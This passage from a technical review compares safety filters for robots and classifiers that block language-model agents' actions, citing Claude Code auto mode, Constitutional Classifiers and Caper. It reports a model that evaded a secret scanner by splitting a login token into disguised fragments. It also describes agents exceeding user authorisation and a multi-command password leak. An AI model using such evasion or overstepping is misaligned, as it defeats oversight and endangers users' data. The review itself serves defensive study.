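UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter but intervened about five times as often. With plain variance, it failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The researchers attribute this to the filter being too cautious, because plain variance combines uncertainty from lack of data with uncertainty from chance. The conservative loss, adapted from the method that Bharadhwaj and colleagues also drew on, performed worse than the ordinary latent filter.

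The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real Franka arm that had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The world model learned from 480 successful runs, 90 collapses and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. When a person controlled the arm remotely, the filter allowed careful tilting and pulling but corrected erratic movements. The researchers then replayed 50 recorded movements that had made the tower collapse, and the tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with an ordinary latent filter. Every replayed movement was dangerous, so this test measured how often the filters missed dangerous movements, not how often they blocked safe ones.

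### An evidential safety critic

*SEVI* applies the second trigger to a safety critic and needs no world model. Its critic learns from the usual risk equation but has evidential outputs. The training loss includes a penalty of

$$|\text{error}| \times (2\nu + \alpha)$$

so a wrong prediction costs more when the network claims strong evidence for it. An error of 2 costs 50 with $\nu = 10$ and $\alpha = 5$, but only 8 with $\nu = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$.

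A recovery policy takes over when either the predicted risk or the uncertainty reaches its own threshold. The researchers set both thresholds using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, then kept them fixed. To train the recovery policy, people remotely steered the robot out of near-failures, 200 times in the real world and 150 times for each simulated task. The policy then learned offline to lower the predicted risk while staying close to the recorded movements.

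On the real robot, a Franka arm had to pick up a USB connector and plug it into a slot without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas above the motherboard. To create unfamiliar conditions, the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. They measured how well each critic could tell unsafe runs from safe ones:

| Critic | Unsafe runs detected, familiar | Safe runs flagged, familiar | Unsafe runs detected, shifted | Safe runs flagged, shifted |
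|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 58% | 19% | 51% | 35% |
| Ensemble | 82% | 25% | 43% | 15% |
| Evidential, risk only | 52% | 20% | 54% | 36% |
| Evidential, risk and uncertainty | 82% | 14% | 57% | 9% |

The evidential critic that used both risk and uncertainty as triggers was the most accurate, but it missed 43 per cent of unsafe runs under shifted conditions. In those conditions, its detection rate was only 3 percentage points higher than that of the evidential critic that used risk alone, while its false alarm rate was 9 per cent rather than 36. Adding a trigger can't remove alarms by itself, so the two versions must have differed in another way, perhaps in their risk thresholds.

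The researchers then counted unsafe events while a task policy learned under each veto. All three vetoes below used the same recovery policy:

| Task | Single-network critic | Evidential critic, risk only | Both triggers | Reduction from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling out a block (simulated) | 220 | 234 | 154 | 30.0% |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 358 | 360 | 310 | 13.4% |
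| Plugging in a USB connector (real) | 35 | 32 | 15 | 57.1% |

With the risk trigger alone, the evidential critic did about as well as the simple one, so nearly all the improvement came from the uncertainty trigger. This is the clearest evidence for a second trigger. The robot also learned the USB task better, succeeding in 83 per cent of final tests, compared with 68 per cent when it used the single-network critic.

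The researchers counted events during ordinary training, so these reductions don't measure performance with the distracting objects and rearranged cables. The task policy did reach new states as it learned, but that is a milder kind of shift. Even with both triggers, the robot averaged 15 unsafe events per three-hour session, or one every 12 minutes.

### Calling a person when a state is novel or risky

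*ThriftyDAgger* uses the same two triggers to call a human supervisor. The system trains several task policies, each on a different random sample of demonstrations. A state counts as novel if these policies propose very different actions, and as risky if a learned critic estimates that the robot has a low chance of completing the task from there. The system relies on the risk estimate only in states that aren't novel.

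The supervisor sets a limit on how often the robot may ask for help, and the system calculates the thresholds from it. If the limit is 1 per cent, the system places each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores in states the robot has already visited. This controls how often the robot calls for help, but not how often it fails to call when it needs to. If 5 per cent of situations need help, two triggers that each respond to 1 per cent must miss most of them.

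In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. With both triggers and a person available to help, the robot succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in 12 without the novelty trigger and in 18 without the risk trigger. Novelty alone isn't enough because a state the robot is likely to fail from, such as the ring being wedged against the cylinder, may be familiar. Twenty successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent, where failure means leaving the task unfinished, not causing an accident.

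A real surgical robot using the system wound a cable around four pegs in all 15 attempts with help and in 12 of 15 without it. In a separate study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for the next best method, and asked for help less often. They stood idle for an average of 26 of the 350 steps.

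### Confidently wrong predictions

All these estimators can give a low uncertainty for a wrong prediction. In Cao and Bansal's test with the slippery patch, UNISafe's uncertainty score was no higher inside the patch than outside, and it stayed below its limit until the collision. The training data contained plenty of ordinary driving, so the networks had all learned the same response to steering. Disagreement among networks can reveal an unfamiliar input, but it can easily miss a familiar one whose outcome has changed.

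A test on a real robot shows both cases. A Franka arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and the researchers replayed movements that had missed the bin. When the movement suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe detected the unfamiliar action and prevented many of the failures. When the world model instead received camera images that were two thirds of a second old, UNISafe responded too weakly, probably because it still classified the old images as normal. In that condition, Cao and Bansal's own filter, which compares each prediction with the next observation, prevented twice as many failures as the best existing filter.

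Their filter took 39.6 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as UNISafe but within the 67 milliseconds available. It complements an uncertainty score rather than replacing it, because a score based on disagreement can warn before the first error.

The image encoder limits both approaches. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* points out that a monitor of model error receives the same latent state as the filter, so it can't detect a difference that the encoder has discarded. If the encoder represents a table with a glass on it the same way as an empty table, the networks' predictions for an empty table can agree perfectly while the arm moves towards the glass.

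Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even for familiar transitions. They add that their ensemble, which is separate from the world model, may not reflect that model's uncertainty. Their method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear later.

### False blocks from harmless novelty

An unfamiliar state may be safe. If a robot in a new kitchen encounters 1,000 unfamiliar states and 10 of them are dangerous, vetoing its action in every one produces 990 false blocks.

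Cao and Bansal saw the practical effect in a simulation where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the timing of the world model's predictions or delayed its observations, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters but often left the task unfinished. Its uncertainty score repeatedly crossed the limit, so the fallback kept taking over and the arm eventually stalled. They suspect that ensembles disagree more often here than in the car simulation because the arm task has more complex images, more possible actions and more varied contact between objects.

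The trigger can also prevent the robot from gathering the data that would make a state familiar, so uncertainty about a blocked action may stay high for as long as the veto is in place. Seo and colleagues suggest using their uncertainty score to decide where the robot should explore, which is nearly the opposite of using it as a veto. A builder could do both by exploring in a simulator or under supervision and applying the veto elsewhere.

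### When the fallback doesn't know the state either

When a veto stops an unfamiliar action, control passes to a fallback that may have no experience of the situation. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) describes such a failure in a simulated cart that must balance a pole while moving to requested positions.

The safety policy first trained for 2 million steps in a simulator where mistakes didn't matter. With the safety policy frozen, a separate task policy then learned to reach the requested positions. The safety policy's critics estimated how many steps it would need to bring the cart and pole back to a stable position. If the estimate rose above 70 steps, or the cart or pole came too close to its limits, the safety policy took over. It returned control to the task policy when the estimate fell below 30.

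This greatly reduced mistakes compared with ordinary training, but some runs still had up to 27. The safety policy was already in control when each mistake happened. In the example Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues analyse, its critics disagreed strongly before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had too little training in those states. The disagreement rose and fell as control switched between the two policies, because the task policy moved the cart towards places that the safety policy had seldom visited during training.

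The results depended heavily on how well the safety policy was trained. The researchers trained four safety policies that differed only in their random seed, and used each in three runs. One had no mistakes in any of its runs, while the worst had more than 25.

The researchers suggest adding disagreement to the switching rule, but this would help only if disagreement rose before the cart entered a state that the safety policy can't handle. After that, the safety policy would fail too. Setting both thresholds to 30 steps eliminated mistakes in every run, but the cart then reached few of the requested positions. The limit on uncertainty should therefore depend on which states the safety policy has practised in, even if the danger score is reliable over a wider range.

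Neither of the two robot systems fully solves this problem. In *SEVI*, uncertainty triggers the recovery policy but isn't part of its reward, so the policy has no direct incentive to return to familiar states. The policy learned from recoveries near known kinds of failure, and an unfamiliar state may resemble none of them. UNISafe trains its fallback to avoid unfamiliar states, but only inside the world model, where predictions about such states are least reliable. In the vase task, its interventions often drove the arm into unfamiliar states from which it couldn't recover.

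The most direct remedy is to give the fallback policy more practice. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose continuing to train this safety policy while the task policy explores. On a real machine, that practice could cause accidents. A simulator avoids them, but the practice helps only if the simulator includes the unfamiliar states.

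## Classifiers that block the actions of language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is a program in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files, clicking on web pages or sending messages. A classifier can check each action before it takes effect. If it blocks one, the system may return a refusal with a reason, ask a person for approval, or halt. Software can usually halt safely, but a robot often can't just stop, so a robot's fallback needs practice in unfamiliar states.

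### A classifier instead of a permission prompt

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the company Anthropic, originally asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files. In its *auto mode*, a language model makes these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Fixed rules settle the simple cases. The agent may read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, without any further check. Anthropic also lets users set rules that forbid an action or always require a prompt, and these apply before the classifier runs.
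2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a fast first stage that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage objects, a second stage looks at the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding.

The classifier works from written instructions, including more than twenty rules about what to block. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When the developers left both in, the classifier did worse on a test set of dangerous actions. When they also removed the user's messages, leaving only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

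Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its employees, on real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and on synthetic attempts to leak data:

| Classifier | False blocks (10,000 ordinary actions) | Misses (52 real unauthorised actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

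The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can only reduce false blocks and add misses. It cleared about 95 per cent of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11 per cent of its correct alarms on real unauthorised actions. The 17 per cent miss rate is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Similarly, whether deleting a folder is a disaster depends on what the user wanted. This problem seldom arises with robot vetoes, because they block outcomes that are never acceptable, such as hitting a pedestrian.

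Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even with consent, such as sending secrets to an outside service (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

Ambiguous requests remain difficult. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test of 128 ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode had a miss rate of 81 per cent. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which never reached the classifier. The account is second-hand and the test was designed to be hard, so the figure is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

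### Where the labels come from

Records of users' approvals may be a poor source of training labels, because users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

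A blocker trained on those decisions would have learned from data in which 86 per cent of the dangerous commands were labelled safe. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the results suggest that routine approval shouldn't be treated as a safety label.

Paying people to look specifically for risky actions produces better labels. For *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave trained annotators up to an hour per website to find actions that change something, such as posting a review or deleting an account. The annotators rated each action as safe, low-risk or high-risk, and three reviewers checked the ratings. The dataset contains 4,939 actions from 193 websites. Actions the annotators left unmarked counted as safe, which is reasonable only if they searched each page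 thoroughly.

Training on these labels enabled a small vision-language model to recognise 76 per cent of high-risk actions, up from 20 per cent. Its accuracy across the three ratings rose from 37 to 80 per cent, but this figure doesn't measure how many harmless actions the model would stop. Some of the test websites were missing from the training data, as were two entire categories, social media and entertainment, where the model did worse than elsewhere. The user chooses which risk level triggers a pause and can then approve, reject or change the action.

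Developers can also generate labels from written rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this approach against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a language model's safeguards. They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model write examples of each, and trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer while the model is writing it and stops the answer if the danger score gets too high.

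In automated tests, the protected model refused more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14 per cent without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points. They protect against harmful text rather than harmful commands, but they show that developers can train a blocker without first collecting examples of accidents.

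### Labelling the moment when text becomes harmful

The classifier that checks answers learns to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole answer will be harmful. This makes it similar to a safety critic without a discount factor, and it shares the critic's problem of determining how much each earlier step contributed to the harm. If two training answers begin identically and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the danger score for their shared beginning towards 0.5, even though that beginning is harmless.

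Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduce this problem by weighting the error at each position $t$ in the answer:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(z_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}$$

Here $z_t$ is the danger score before the system converts it to a probability, averaged over the last few positions. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly training concentrates on high scores and is not the veto's threshold. With $\tau = 1$, a position that scores 5 gets about 22,000 times as much weight as one that scores −5. The classifier can therefore rate the harmless beginning of a harmful answer as harmless with almost no penalty. A single confident false alarm in a harmless answer brings a large penalty, which is appropriate when one alarm stops the whole answer.

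Unlike the veto for a fast car, this classifier can usually wait until the harmful part begins.

Cunningham and colleagues' system judges the answer together with the question, because attackers had learned to disguise answers with code words that made sense only in context. A classifier that uses little compute checks all traffic by reading the guarded model's internal activations, and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a classifier that uses more. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic for refusal, far below the earlier figure of 0.38 per cent. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with a comparable threshold, it refused only 0.073 per cent, so the new architecture explains little of the drop.

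Paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if the new system were no more robust and the attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

### Running the command before approving it

The text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. The project's settings determine what "clean" deletes. In one project it removes only files the computer can recreate, and in another it removes the source code and its history. A classifier that reads only the command has to make the same decision in both projects.

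Their system, Caper, runs the command before deciding:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records changed files, attempts to connect to the network, and reads of passwords and other protected data.
3. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, the system keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

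Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems. On a benchmark of 682 programming tasks, 6.7 per cent of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with the others. On a second benchmark, where a harmless-looking command started a tool that destroyed files, the rates were 7.8 per cent for Caper and 35.3 to 94.1 per cent for the others.

Each of the second benchmark's 102 dangerous tasks had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked 1 per cent of the safe twins. The researchers designed the dangerous tasks to hide the danger from anyone who read only the command, which favoured Caper. Caper's smaller advantage on the first benchmark is probably a better guide to ordinary use.

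When the approver received predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm decreased but false blocks did not. Latent safety filters for robots have to rely on predictions because a robot can't undo an action such as spilling a bag of sweets. Caper can undo changes to its workspace, but it can't recall an email or reverse a payment. It therefore cuts off the network during the test run, so the run may not show what a program would do after a successful download.

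Anthropic has also given its classifier more information about the workspace, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the changes with synthetic attacks. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught.

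### Harm spread over several commands

Suppose a user asks an agent to update a project's documentation and upload the changes. The agent runs three commands:

| Command | Effect when judged alone |
|---|---|
| `cp .env docs/example-settings.txt` | Copies a settings file within the project |
| `git add docs && git commit -m "Add example"` | Records the change on the user's computer |
| `git push` | Uploads the changes, as requested |

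The settings file contains a database password, and the project is public. After the third command, anyone can read the password.

A classifier that scores each command separately might give danger scores of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.02 to three commands that are harmful together, and all three would pass a threshold of 0.2. Adding the scores doesn't help, because the total is only 0.08, while 25 unrelated harmless commands that each score 0.01 would total 0.25 and exceed the threshold.

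The classifier needs a record showing that the upload includes the file copied earlier. It can then prevent the leak by blocking the last command, since nothing has left the computer before that point. In the terms used for robots, this catastrophe is locally avoidable. The classifier needs only information about past commands, whereas the veto for the fast car depended on predicting what would happen later.

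Auto mode's classifier receives the earlier commands and checks whether the destination is public. It is not given the file's contents, so it has to infer from the name `.env` that the file may hold a password. Caper would report the first command as reading protected data.

Memory alone may not be enough when an agent works around a block. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never saw the complete token. This model got around the scanner during a task, whereas the Road Runner agent needed 16 million frames of training to learn to get past a blocker.

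OpenAI responded with a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions. It gives no miss or false-block rates. It rated all the remaining misses as low severity, but one was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it could run, so its low rating is little reassurance about the safeguards.

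### When the verdict is right but the response fails

After a block, auto mode gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer approach. Ending the session after every block would be impractical, because even at a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 500 actions has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one false block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, a person has to take over. If nobody is available, the program stops.

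These limits matter because an agent can try again after a refusal. If each new version of a dangerous action independently had a 17 per cent chance of getting through, the agent would have a 43 per cent chance of succeeding within three attempts. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a classifier that catches one version will probably catch similar ones. Even so, the miss rate per action can understate the risk from a persistent agent.

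An agent may also fail to act on correct advice. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SafeBranch*, studied simulated household agents supervised by GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The benchmark's own rules detected hazards before an action, and GPT-4o then explained the problem and suggested a correction. Across 147 tasks, these rules raised an alarm at 56 of 958 steps, and every alarm was correct. Even so, 46 runs were unsafe:

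| Runs | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | The critic named a missing clean-up step, but the agent's new plan left it out again | The agent left open a cabinet containing a cleaning product |
| 6 | The agent got stuck, and the system ended the run before the final safety check | The microwave stayed on |
| 5 | The agent couldn't carry out the correction, so the system executed the original unsafe action | The agent had to wet a cloth before wiping off mud, but didn't |

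The counts add up to 45, although the paper assigns all 46 runs to these causes. In at least 39 of them, the critic had identified the danger but the response failed, so more accurate detection would not have helped. The five runs in the last row result from a design choice to allow the blocked action whenever the correction failed. The Road Runner blocker needed a similar exception to keep the game going, but a household agent that is only planning its next step could stop and ask.

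The supervised agent still completed 52.4 per cent of the tasks safely, compared with 35.5 per cent for an agent that Lee and colleagues trained to act safely without supervision.

A classifier can also flag harmful text correctly but block it too late. During tests of the original Constitutional Classifiers, one attack appeared to defeat the system on all the test questions. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens, or pieces of text, afterward.

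### Which lessons from robotics carry over

Stopping is a much better fallback for software than for a car on a motorway, but an agent halted halfway through converting a database may leave the database unusable. Before relying on a halt, the builder has to check which operations the system can safely interrupt. Software actions are also easier to undo, provided all their effects stay in a workspace that the system can restore.

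Language models have already learned a good deal about dangerous commands, so they need fewer accidents to learn from than a new safety critic does. But they often lack information about the current workspace and what the user has authorised. More training can't supply information that the classifier never receives, just as it can't supply what a robot's camera doesn't capture.

These classifiers face almost the same shortage of real test examples. Anthropic had only 52 real unauthorised actions to test on, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous before anyone can record and label it. Showing a miss rate below 0.1 per cent would take roughly 3,000. Synthetic examples are easy to produce, but the classifier missed 5.7 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent of the real ones. Part of that gap may exist because the two sets contained different kinds of danger, but good results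 on synthetic attacks can't replace tests on the mistakes agents actually make.
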